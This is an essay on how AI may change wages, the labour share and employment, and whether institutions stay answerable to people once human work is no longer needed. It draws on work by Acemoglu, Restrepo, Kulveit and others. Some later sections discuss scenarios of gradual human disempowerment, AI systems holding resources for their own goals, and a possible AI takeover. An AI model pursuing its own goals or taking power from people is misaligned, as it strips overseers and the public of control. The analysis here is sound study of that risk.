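Much of the debate builds on the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) and later papers. In this model, a job is a bundle of tasks, and firms assign each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation moves a task from people to machines.

Suppose making a loan takes ten tasks, the bank spends a tenth of its revenue on each, and people do eight of them. Their pay is then 80 percent of revenue. If software takes over two of the eight and the bank still spends a tenth of its revenue on each task, pay falls to 60 percent of revenue. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. But the software also makes loans cheaper, so the bank may lend more and need more of the six tasks that people still do. Total pay rises only if revenue grows by more than a third. Software that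 is only just good enough to replace workers is therefore the most likely to reduce their total pay, because it takes over their tasks without making loans much cheaper.

New tasks for people raise their share of revenue. Suppose the bank now needs people to audit the lending agent and to hear appeals from refused applicants, and spends as much on each of these tasks as on an old one. People then do eight of the twelve tasks, and their pay recovers to 67 percent of revenue. According to Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, about 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940. But the new work often went to people other than those who had been displaced, and few displaced factory workers became programmers.

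Auditing and appeals are forms of oversight, so these new tasks would strengthen people's control over lending as well as raise their pay. If the two new tasks were advertising and sales instead, pay would recover just as much, but people would not regain control over lending.

### How easily AI can stand in for people

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms swap one input for another when relative prices change. If the elasticity between AI and human work is 2 and AI becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to people, firms use about 2 percent more AI per hour of human work. AI's share of their spending rises, even though each unit costs less. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only about 0.5 percent more, and AI's share of spending falls.

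A standard formula shows what this does to wages. Call the amount of AI A, the amount of human work H and the elasticity σ, and give AI and people equal weight. Output is then

Y = (½·A^r + ½·H^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

If employers pay people what an extra hour of their work adds to output, the wage is ½·(Y/H)^(1/σ). The labour share, the fraction of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital, is the wage times H, divided by Y.

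When A and H are both 1, output is 1, the wage is 0.5 and the labour share is 50 percent, whatever the elasticity. If A then rises to 100 while H stays at 1, an elasticity of 2 makes r equal to ½, so output rises to (½·10 + ½)², or 30.25. The wage is half the square root of output, so it rises to 2.75, 5.5 times its starting level. The labour share falls to 2.75/30.25, or about 9 percent.

| Elasticity | Output rises to | Wage rises to | Labour share | Output lost if all human work stopped |
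|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 3.9 times | 99% | 100% |
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 30 times | 5.5 times | 9% | 17% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 times | no change | 1% | 1% |

People can grow much richer while their share of the economy shrinks. Workers are better off at an elasticity of 2 than at 0.5, because at 0.5 they keep nearly all the income but the economy is much smaller.

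The last column of the table matters more for control. Leverage is the influence people have because an institution needs their work, taxes, spending or cooperation. With an elasticity of 2, a complete stop to human work would have reduced output by 75 percent before the growth in AI, but would reduce it by only 17 percent afterwards. People would be 5.5 times richer, but institutions could ignore their threats to stop working far more easily.

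More AI never lowers the wage in this formula, so AI counts as a complement to human work even at an elasticity of 2. This is partly because the formula keeps the weights on human work and AI fixed. In the task model, automation takes tasks away from people, which is more like reducing the weight on human work. With an elasticity of 2 and a hundredfold rise in AI, that weight would have to fall from 50 percent to about 5 percent before the wage fell below its starting level.

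### Which tasks AI takes

A single elasticity does not distinguish between kinds of human work. Autor and Thompson compare two American occupations that seemed equally open to computerisation forty years ago. Since then, accounting clerks' wages have risen 39 percent and their employment has fallen 32 percent, while inventory clerks' wages have fallen 13 percent and their employment has grown 175 percent.

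Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks computers took over. Accounting software took over filing and arithmetic and left the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do what remained, and those who could earned more. Scanners and inventory systems took over the expert part of an inventory clerk's job, the tracking and pricing calculations, and left counting and stocking. Far more people could do that work, so employment rose and pay fell. Across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, wages rose 18 percent when an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation.

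AI could either replace human work at the bank or raise its value. If software compiles the lists of debts and leaves the judgement to people, the bank will probably employ a few highly paid underwriters who can tell when a ranking is wrong. If software judges the risk and people chase missing documents, the bank might employ more people than before, but none of them could tell when a ranking is wrong. The second outcome looks better if measured by the number of jobs, but it leaves people with much less control over the bank's lending.

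### How far automation can go

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model human work as tasks of differing complexity and assume that machines can do increasingly complex ones over time. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can.) If enough harder tasks always remain for people, wages may rise forever. If task complexity has a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then, if automation pushes people into the remaining tasks faster than the economy builds up the capital that makes their work productive.

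The outlook for wages is worse when production depends on a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land. In a simulation by Korinek and Suh where such a resource accounts for a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years. Human labour stops being scarce after about 25 years, even though there are always some tasks that only people can do.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work, including physical work through machines, and that computing power keeps growing. He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy needs it to keep growing, and "supplementary" if it doesn't. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, perhaps with people alongside. An hour of human work is then worth the computing power it saves. If a bank could replace an underwriter with $20,000 of computing a year, it would pay her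 no more than that. Supplementary work may stay entirely human, but its pay is capped in a similar way, because firms would automate it if wages rose above the cap.

Output in this economy is the sum of what computers and people produce, as in the last row of the table, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion brains together perform fewer than 10²⁸. Computers might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. These figures are very rough, but the gap is so wide that even large errors would hardly matter.

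However, workers as a group need not be poorer than they would have been without AI. Restrepo imagines moving a representative sample of them to a zone without AI, where they produce as much as they did before AI. If they produced more there than they earn in the AI economy, the move would raise total output. But Restrepo assumes that competitive markets already organize production efficiently, so no move can raise total output. Total wages must therefore be at least as high as before AI.

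This proof compares the AI economy with one that has no computing power, so workers' pay could still fall painfully from a later peak. Restrepo's own model includes such falls. When AI learns the last task that made a skill scarce, the wage premium for that skill disappears, and the drop is sudden if computing power is plentiful. The proof fails if the AI economy can outbid the zone for land or energy that the zone needs. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, doubt that going from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers. (Neil Thompson also co-wrote *Beyond Job Displacement*.) They add that the owners of AI systems might become powerful enough to pay workers less than their work is worth, whereas Restrepo's argument assumes that workers are paid what their work is worth.

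Restrepo gives decision making as a possible example of bottleneck work. In his model, AI systems would come to make decisions, as they would produce energy, because growth requires more of both than people can supply. He suggests that judicial work might be supplementary, meaning that the economy could grow without it, and so could stay with people.

The case against a vanishing labour share often rests on weak links, which are scarce tasks that hold back total output. The idea is associated with the economist Charles Jones. With an elasticity of 0.5 in the formula above, even unlimited AI would only double output, because human work would limit the rest. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies similar reasoning to physical work. If output depends on an essential physical task that no amount of computing can automate, physical work has a weight of 30 percent, and the elasticity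 between physical and cognitive work is 1, then people who do physical work end up with 30 percent of income however fast computing grows. Restrepo's assumptions rule out such a task, so the dispute is about whether one exists.

Doing the weak-link task gives people leverage, though not necessarily over the decisions they care about. Suppose the bank's weak link is driving out to check that a bakery's ovens exist. The inspectors could halt lending if they all stayed home at once, but software would still choose which bakeries they visit and which get a loan.

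Some work may also keep its value because a person does it. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, has argued that demand for human-made services could sustain human work as machines make other things cheap. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since few people would pay to watch a computer win a race. They also cite evidence that people shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. Restrepo replies that an AI therapist that knew you perfectly and never got tired might eventually win you over. This objection doesn't seem to apply to sport. The case for human-made services also assumes that customers have money to spend, which would be a problem if most income went to the owners of computers. Even if musicians and carers were well paid, software could still run banks and ministries.

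### If checking is the scarce input

People might keep both their value and their control if the scarce work were checking what AI does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory on this idea. Automating a task gets cheaper as computing does, but verifying the result takes human time and experience, so its cost falls much more slowly, if at all. More and more work therefore becomes cheap for AI agents to do but too expensive for people to check. Comparing the two costs gives four kinds of work, shown here with examples from the bank.

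| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: listing a firm's debts from its bank statements | Runaway risk zone: judging a ten-year loan to a new kind of business |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone: inspecting a bakery's ovens | Pure tacit zone: sensing whether a founder would cope in a crisis |

The runaway risk zone is the dangerous one because firms can profit from using AI there without checking it. Suppose the agent saves the bank $200 in staff time per loan, and a proper check by an expert costs $300. Unchecked mistakes cost the bank an average of $100 per loan and cost borrowers and other lenders $250. The bank would lose $100 per loan if it checked the agent's work, so it will use the agent unchecked and gain $100, even though the bank, borrowers and other lenders together lose $150. If the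 law made the bank pay for all $350 of damage, it would go back to using people or look for a cheaper way to check.

Catalini and colleagues expect income to move towards people who can verify results and take responsibility for them. They also write that this group could shrink as training posts disappear and as experts help automate their own work, which they call the "codifier's curse". For example, an underwriter who writes down how she judges loans is supplying training data for the software that may replace her. An AI system used to check another's work may share its blind spots.

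Of the mechanisms in these theories, a scarcity of human verification would link pay to control most closely, because a person who checks a loan and can reject it has some say over the outcome. But that requires firms to pay for checking, and the theory predicts that many won't. Firms may also pay for checking that is only nominal. A loan officer who has 72 seconds per file could earn a good salary as a verifier mainly because someone has to be liable when a loan goes wrong.

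The theory also depends on verification remaining slow and being done by people. That seems right for a ten-year loan but less so for programming, where automated tests catch many mistakes quickly.

### When human firms disappear

Human work could shrink gradually inside firms that also use AI, or disappear when firms that rely on human workers go out of business. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) show in *Organizing Intelligence* when each happens. Their model separates competence, or skill at tasks, from coordination, which determines how well output holds up as a firm grows.

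In their example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average scores on the two tasks, which penalises weak spots, so a coder alone scores 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. A coder and a writer together average 5 on each task, so they score 5. An AI system that scored 3 on both tasks would outscore every person tested alone, but not a coder and a writer working together. This is one reason why high benchmark scores can coincide with little change in employment.

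Coordination limits how big a firm should get. In the example, the best size is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 workers, where c is the average coordination score. The best firm has six workers at a score of 0.75 and 34 at 0.95, and above 1 there is no limit. Two human coordinators in the model score only 1 on each task but earn nearly ten times what they could get outside the firm, because they make everyone else more productive. If AI surpasses every person at the tasks but still coordinates poorly, coordinators earn more than coders and writers, though all earn much less than before. If AI surpasses everyone at coordination too, the coordinators lose their jobs, while coders and writers can still find work in a small market.

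Human work declines gradually if a mixed workforce of people and AI produces more per worker than the average of an all-human and an all-AI one, because firms then mix the two and trim the human part over time. In one run, AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its task scores rise from 3 to 3.4, and the number of coders and writers at work falls continuously from 4.58 to zero. If mixing does not raise output in this way, all-human firms compete with all-AI firms, and the decline can be sudden. In another run, AI's task scores stay at 4 while its coordination rises from 0.80. All twelve coders and writers keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when they all lose them at once.

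The same logic applies to banks. Suppose each employee of an all-human bank makes 20 loans a year and could earn $60,000 elsewhere. The bank then needs at least $3,000 a loan to keep its staff. If all-AI banks can make a loan for $3,500, competition holds the price there and the human bank can pay each employee $70,000. If the AI banks' cost falls to $3,100, the human bank can pay $62,000. At $2,900 it could pay only $58,000, so its staff leave and it closes. Falling pay was the only warning, because employment held steady until the bank closed. Even pay may not fall in advance if no all-AI banks are operating yet. In the run with twelve specialists, the wage premium vanished at the same moment as the jobs.

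This difference matters considerably for control, because the directors and the regulator of a mixed bank can watch people's role shrink and may be able to stop it at a point they like. In the sudden case, a regulator who counted decisive coalitions bank by bank would find the human banks entirely under human control until the day they closed. Their directors would have kept their authority by refusing to delegate, but this would not have prevented the closures.

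Imas and colleagues stress that their results are not forecasts. Real banks need licences, and some customers may prefer to deal with people. They also cite an estimate that doubling the number of AI agents on a job raises output by only about 40 to 60 percent, so today's agents coordinate poorly. But the human firms in the example disappeared while AI still coordinated less well than the human coordinators, so it could be too late to respond once AI surpasses people at everything.

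### What the employment data show

The largest body of current evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time American employees each month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by how many of the occupation's tasks a language model could do, then compared employment before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

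They found no general displacement. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

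Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them. Those already employed became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, as did young workers in other occupations. The employment declines were also concentrated where people use Claude mainly to automate tasks. For the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automating use. For those aged 41 to 49, it was about 2 points higher for each standard deviation increase in use that complements people. AI may therefore be replacing knowledge that people learn from textbooks while raising the value of knowledge they get from experience. But these categories describe conversations with Claude, and people can hand it a task without losing their jobs to it.

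Factors other than AI may explain why young workers' employment has lagged in the occupations most exposed to it. At firms with records back to 2018, their employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations was 17.9 percentage points below that in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates barely changes this gap, and adjusting for remote work reduces it to 15.2 points. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation roughly halves it, to 9.1. Adjusting for all three leaves a gap of 8.0 points with a standard error of 5.7, so the true gap could be zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that firms may have cut back on graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, or that AI may affect graduates most because it is good at what colleges teach.

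Exposed and unexposed occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In their own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists call the patterns descriptive and say they cannot yet establish how much of them AI caused.

Some evidence from other countries looks similar. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found negative effects on the hiring of young, AI-exposed workers in both Britain and the United States, beginning in 2022. An Irish government report, as Gizmodo describes it, also found that firms were adjusting mainly through hiring. A general slump in hiring could add to this pattern, because people in exposed occupations more often start work at 22 or later and so depend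 on new openings at that age. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, finds that the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and IT, but says studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment because too little time has passed and firms have adopted it only modestly. The case for substitution is stronger in computer programming, where INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, finds a downturn in employment over two years while the sector's value added has been rising, in both France and the United States.

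Firms' expectations are no clearer. Genre and Parpais describe a survey of about 7,000 firms by the French central bank, the Banque de France, in which firms expect AI to reduce employment moderately over three years. A wider European survey, discussed by the Banque de France (2026), found that manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth. This may be because growing firms are quicker to invest in AI.

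In these data, AI appears to substitute for junior staff and perhaps complement senior staff in the same occupations, so no single elasticity describes its effect well. Autor and Thompson predicted that AI coding tools would lower pay for junior programmers but might bring more people into the field. Across exposed occupations, ADP's data show young people's employment falling while base pay has changed little, although Imas and colleagues cite other research that found a 4.2 percent fall in starting wages. The data cannot settle whether there is a hardest task, because machines are nowhere near doing all the others.

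The payroll study is also poorly suited to detecting sudden displacement. Its main sample includes only firms that ADP observed throughout the period, so it omits any firm that relied on human workers and closed in 2024, as well as any AI-heavy firm that opened in 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they let firms enter and leave, but they caution that ADP's clients may not fully represent new businesses. Imas and colleagues cite a study in which startups built around AI employed 25 percent fewer people than other startups of the same age. If human work disappears because new firms replace old ones, and not because existing firms cut staff, the evidence should appear in startups like these.

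### Why a high wage is not a say

Employers pay people for what their work adds, whether or not they have effective control over decisions. A juror in an American federal court gets about $50 a day and helps decide whether someone goes to prison. A specialist who maintains a bank's servers may earn far more and have no influence on who gets a loan.

Suppose the oven inspector's pay rises to $300,000 because no robot can do her job. Lending now depends more on her, and she could bargain for more money or shorter hours. She still does not see the applications, set the policy or hear from the firms that software turned away. She might become less willing to object to a bad loan, since she has far more to lose. But high pay would also let her save enough to quit, and an employer who can't replace her has to take that threat seriously.

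People could also get their income from owning AI instead of working. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns. Autor and Thompson propose "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a stake in productive assets from birth. Shares can carry votes, so owning them might give people some formal authority over firms, which a monthly state payment would not. But a citizen with one share in every bank would have little reason to study any of them. Aghion and Tirole describe shareholders as having limited control over their own boards, and this citizen would be even less informed than those shareholders.

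## Whether institutions still answer to people they no longer need

A citizen who owns one share in every bank may have little influence as a shareholder, but banks and governments have other reasons to pay attention to her. She votes, pays taxes and chooses where to borrow. If she is a police officer or a tax inspector, she can also drag her feet over an order she thinks is wrong. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could weaken most of these reasons without anybody intending it. Their argument comes down to five premises:

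1. Firms, governments and other institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI reduces that need.
3. Competition punishes institutions that keep people in charge anyway.
4. The economy, culture and the state influence one another, so when one drifts away from what people want, it tends to pull the others along.
5. The resulting loss of human influence becomes permanent.

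A reader can accept some of these premises and reject others. The fifth, for example, depends on how much people would lose by taking decisions back, so it could be false even if the other four are true.

### Explicit and implicit control

People exercise explicit control on purpose, by voting, boycotting a company or going on strike. They have implicit control because institutions cannot run without them. Suppose the bank's directors would like to seize a baker's ovens the day after she misses a payment. If they did, customers who read about it and moved their accounts would be using explicit control. But the directors may never try, because they expect some officers to warn the baker, mislay the paperwork or resign. This is implicit control, and it makes the policy milder without anyone voting or complaining. An AI agent that collected debts as instructed would remove this restraint, even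 though customers could still leave.

Governments have depended on people in much the same way. They need workers to tax, soldiers and police to carry out orders, and officials to apply the law, all of whom can refuse or use their discretion. Even totalitarian governments have needed people to staff their security services. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit control is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

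Most people can steer firms by what they buy because they earn money by working. Pay for work has made up about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI took people's jobs, they would lose influence over firms both as workers and as consumers.

People could lose control without becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay rich, or get richer, while their influence over the economy shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Duvenaud told Wiblin that people might enjoy luxury apartments for a long time while a machine economy grows around them, and that the frightening phase would begin once some basic resource became scarce. People could not foresee that phase from incomes or economic growth,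 because both would look excellent until then.

### Governments that live on oil

Rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their people, are the closest thing to a test of the first premise. Their rulers need the public's work and consent less than other rulers do, and can buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups. If the premise is right, these rulers should give the public less say.

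Michael Ross, a political scientist, tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for income, religion and region. He found some support for three explanations: governments with oil money taxed little and spent generously, which reduced demands for a say in government; they spent more on internal security; and oil wealth did not move people into the industrial and service jobs that might have led them to press for democracy.

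These comparisons cannot easily show that oil was the cause. A weak government may fail to build other industries, leaving the country reliant on oil, and may also keep it from becoming democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. If oil keeps dictators in power, countries should become less democratic, or democratise more slowly, as they come to rely on it. Haber and Menaldo found no such tendency.

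Andersen and Ross answered in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that looking at two centuries of data as a whole hides a break in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries, so governments there had much less oil money to fund themselves. Then governments took over the industry. Andersen and Ross find that since then, autocracies with more oil have been less likely to become democracies. The dispute continues, and Ross still considers many puzzles unresolved in his review of the field, *Politics of the resource curse*.

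An experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo tested part of this argument more directly. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Jonathan Weigel studied a city where the government sent property tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. People in those neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government. Being taxed apparently led some people to demand a say, although this does not show that the government listened.

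The oil evidence suggests that autocrats with their own income find it easier to remain autocrats. That is a narrower claim than the first premise, because Kulveit and colleagues also expect established democracies to decay. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. Many of the countries that stand to earn most from AI are already democracies, so Norway may be a better guide to their future than Saudi Arabia.

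Unlike oil income, AI profits would go first to companies, often in another country, and governments would have to tax them. A government might then depend on a few AI companies for revenue instead of millions of taxpayers. Those companies could lobby for lower taxes or threaten to move abroad, which an oil field cannot do, so citizens might have more to fear from AI income than from oil income.

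Pensioners seem to be a counterexample to the first premise, because most do no paid work but still have considerable political influence. Since 2011, the British government has promised to raise the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5 percent. Few politicians dare to abandon the promise, because older people vote in large numbers. Explicit control, in this case through voting, can evidently protect people even when their work is not needed.

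But a government that mistreated pensioners would also anger the workers whose taxes it needs, since they have parents and expect to retire themselves. Many pensioners also have homes and savings from decades of work. No country has yet tested how well votes protect people when hardly anyone's work is needed.

### Which people AI makes less necessary

The second premise could hold even if AI did only some jobs. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) argues that AI could weaken democracy just by replacing the people who handle information in large organisations. He starts from a division that became obvious during the covid-19 pandemic. People he calls "networkers" could work from home, because they received text, data and images, applied their knowledge, and sent out more text, data and images. "Caretakers" had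 to go out because they looked after something or someone in a particular place. At the bank, the loan officer is a networker and the person who inspects ovens is a caretaker.

Networkers were the privileged group in the pandemic, but generative AI can learn to imitate their work if it has enough examples of how experts do it. By contrast, earlier technology replaced human muscle with motors and made human brains more useful, because electric communication brought them information from far away. During the 20th century, a growing share of people worked in large organisations processing information. Myerson thinks this highly literate middle class may have helped democracy spread. He expects that if AI pushes its members back into caretaking and makes administration cheap, organisations will become larger and fewer people will direct them.

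If each manager can supervise eight people, a hypothetical bank with 4,096 staff who deal with customers needs 585 people above them: 512 managers, 64 more senior managers, eight above those, and a chief executive. If AI summarised everyone's work well enough for each manager to supervise 64 people, the bank would need only 64 managers and a chief executive. Each of the 520 people who left could see something of how the bank treated its borrowers, and could have objected, resigned or called a journalist. But the chief executive might understand the bank better with one layer of managers below her instead of three, and shareholders and regulators could then hold her more clearly responsible for what it did.

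Myerson presents the link between the middle class and democracy as a possibility, and it has exceptions. India held its first general election in 1951–52, when most of its people worked on the land and fewer than one in five could read. Myerson's account also leaves caretakers with some leverage, since a city that needs nurses, electricians and bus drivers has to bargain with them. But they may bargain mainly over pay and conditions, and a nurse sees less of how a ministry sets its budget than the clerk who used to prepare it.

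### Whether dropping human review pays

The third premise is that institutions that keep people in charge lose to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to fall behind because AI will make better and faster decisions about investment and supplies, and governments to face similar pressure from rival states. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* imagines a company whose share price plummets after the board overrules its AI, because the AI had the better strategy.

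Few studies have compared whole firms to see whether those that remove human review do better. Results from single tasks are mixed. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, adding human approval to the automated check would have stopped hardly any more of them, so a firm that dropped the approval would have lost little. But a firm that replaces staff with AI may build up what Rohde calls capability debt, and discover only later that it needed those staff. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 the company began recruiting people for customer service again, after its chief executive admitted that the focus on cost had lowered quality.

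Companies that keep human review could lose out to competitors even where review saves more than it costs. Suppose the bank makes 10,000 loans a year and spends $100 on reviewing each, or $1 million in total. The reviewers stop 40 bad loans a year that would have cost the bank $40,000 each, or $1.6 million. But a bad loan takes two years to fail, so a rival of the same size that drops its reviewers is $2 million ahead after two years. From the third year it earns $600,000 a year less than the bank, but its total earnings stay ahead until the sixth. Shareholders who compared five years of results would prefer the rival, and by then they might have replaced the bank's directors with people who promised to drop the reviewers too.

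Liability makes institutions bear some of these costs sooner. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Regulators can act faster than courts. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business the following year, while Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding.

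But Waymo's taxis have no human driver either. The authorities punished unsafe automation, and a safer automated company benefited. Liability, regulation and unhappy customers give firms a reason to avoid bad results, but these pressures keep people in charge only as long as people are the cheapest way to avoid those results. If customers prefer to deal with a person, or a law requires one, firms have a reason to keep people even when the software makes fewer mistakes.

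The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that people and organisations will stay in control. They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, because organisations have to redesign their work around a new technology before it changes much. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their work, Narayanan expects people's work to shift towards specifying what AI should do and controlling how it does it, much as the Industrial Revolution moved people from manual work to running machines. This control includes audits, monitoring, limits on access and automatic shut-offs, so a person doesn't have to approve each decision. Radiology is a favourite example. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but has 55 percent more radiologists than it did nine years earlier, when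 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton urged people to stop training them.

Slow adoption would give people time to notice a loss of control, but it does not show that they would keep control. *AI is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor could be completely right about the pace and still tell us nothing about the world in 50 years, when machines might do whatever work people had moved into. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately avoid predicting that far. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, compares looking that far ahead to predicting electricity or computers before the Industrial Revolution. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan also limits the framework to a world without a discontinuity, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves.

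People might also keep only formal control. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* cites an interview in which Narayanan expects chief executives to defer to AI on most or all of a company's big decisions. Such an executive would have formal authority, and her job would be to specify goals. By Aghion and Tirole's account, her effective control would depend on how much she knew about the company from sources other than the AI.

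### If people own the AI

Even if nobody needs human work, people could still own the machines that replace it. A bank's AI lending agent, for example, earns money for the bank's shareholders, who can spend it as they like. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to owners of capital, who are people. He accepts that most people might own very little, and concludes that AI is more likely to concentrate economic power in a few people than to take it from everyone.

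In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), AI researcher Beren Millidge replies that owning most of the old economy does not ensure control of the new one. Millidge compares future humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the political system, and industry needed huge investment, so they seemed perfectly placed to dominate it. Within one or two centuries they had become a minor force. Duvenaud uses the same comparison and adds kings, who once claimed absolute power and ended up as figureheads.

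Millidge gives five reasons for the aristocrats' decline:

- **New kinds of capital.** Wealth moved from farmland to factories and railways, and could move again, to computing power and AI systems.
- **No way to own a bit of everything.** Most growth came from new firms, and investors cannot buy into every new firm, even with today's index funds.
- **Leakage.** An owner who cannot tell what an opportunity is worth charges too little for the use of his capital, and whoever runs the business keeps the difference.
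- **Dilution.** Even a small leak compounds when the economy grows fast.
- **Weak control over managers.** Owners spread their attention over many companies, while managers concentrate on one and know far more about it.

Leakage and dilution can together reduce owners' relative power even as the owners grow much richer. Suppose one group owns everything, the economy doubles every few years, and newcomers keep 10 percent of whatever the original group's capital earns. After one doubling, the group owns 1.9 units out of 2, or 95 percent. After ten doublings, it is 613 times richer than at the start, but its share has fallen to 60 percent. After twenty, its share is 36 percent.

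The newcomers who overtook the aristocrats were people, though. For humanity as a whole to lose its share, AI systems would have to keep some of the wealth, and today no legal system lets software own property in its own right. Davidson sees no competitive reason to change that, since a person can let an AI system make as much money as possible and still own all the money. Christiano, in *Machine intelligence and capital*, suggests that past owners could not keep control because the most important resource was people, and nobody can control the next generation of people. He adds that owners might be able to control AI systems much more firmly.

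The law could, however, let some resources pass out of human control. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through companies called "A-corps", which people would own, so that there is always someone to hold liable for what an agent does. But the paper also describes an owner who finds it worthwhile to give an AI system a "salary" by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals.

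Millidge's last reason applies even if the law doesn't change, because owners can lose control of a business while keeping their shares. In an online discussion of the Kulveit paper, *Gradual disempowerment*, a reader objects that shareholders already have little idea what their companies do, yet the companies serve their interests well enough. This is a good answer to a worry about dividends, but it is less reassuring to shareholders who want the bank to treat bakers fairly and cannot tell whether it does.

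The comparison with kings is weaker than the one with aristocrats because English kings lost power largely through open conflict. Parliament's side fought Charles I in a civil war and beheaded him in 1649, and his son James II fled the country in 1688 when a foreign army invaded and his own nobles turned against him. Later kings had good reason to give way peacefully. If AI systems took power from people by similar means, the change would look more like the sudden takeover that Kulveit and colleagues set aside.

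Owners could also keep too much control. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns of a static society with a permanent ruling caste that would have less reason to care about everyone else because it no longer needed them. Duvenaud concedes that people might collect a small income from a vast machine economy forever, and calls this one of the "fuzzier parts" of his story. He doubts that a state would necessarily keep enforcing the property rights of people who neither produce nor decide anything. If he is right, owners too would depend on the government's goodwill.

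### If AI does what its users want

Here, an AI system is aligned if it does what the people it works for want. Davidson thinks alignment would do much to prevent gradual disempowerment. Leaders with truthful and highly capable AI advisers would learn that their policies were about to make them lose control, and would have strong reason to change those policies. He also sees nothing wrong with letting an aligned AI system make a decision if it would decide better than people. Since the problem would build gradually, people could study it as it appeared, with AI's help.

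Even if each adviser serves its client faithfully, the clients may still harm one another. Suppose two banks each earn $10 million a year if both keep human review. If only one drops it, that bank earns $12 million and the other $6 million. If both drop it, each earns $8 million. An honest adviser would tell either bank to drop review, because doing so earns it $2 million more whatever the other bank does. But if both follow that advice, each earns $2 million a year less than if both had kept review. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* asks whether faithful AI diplomats could stop an arms race between rival territories, or whether cleverer ones would just find more elaborate ways to make threats.

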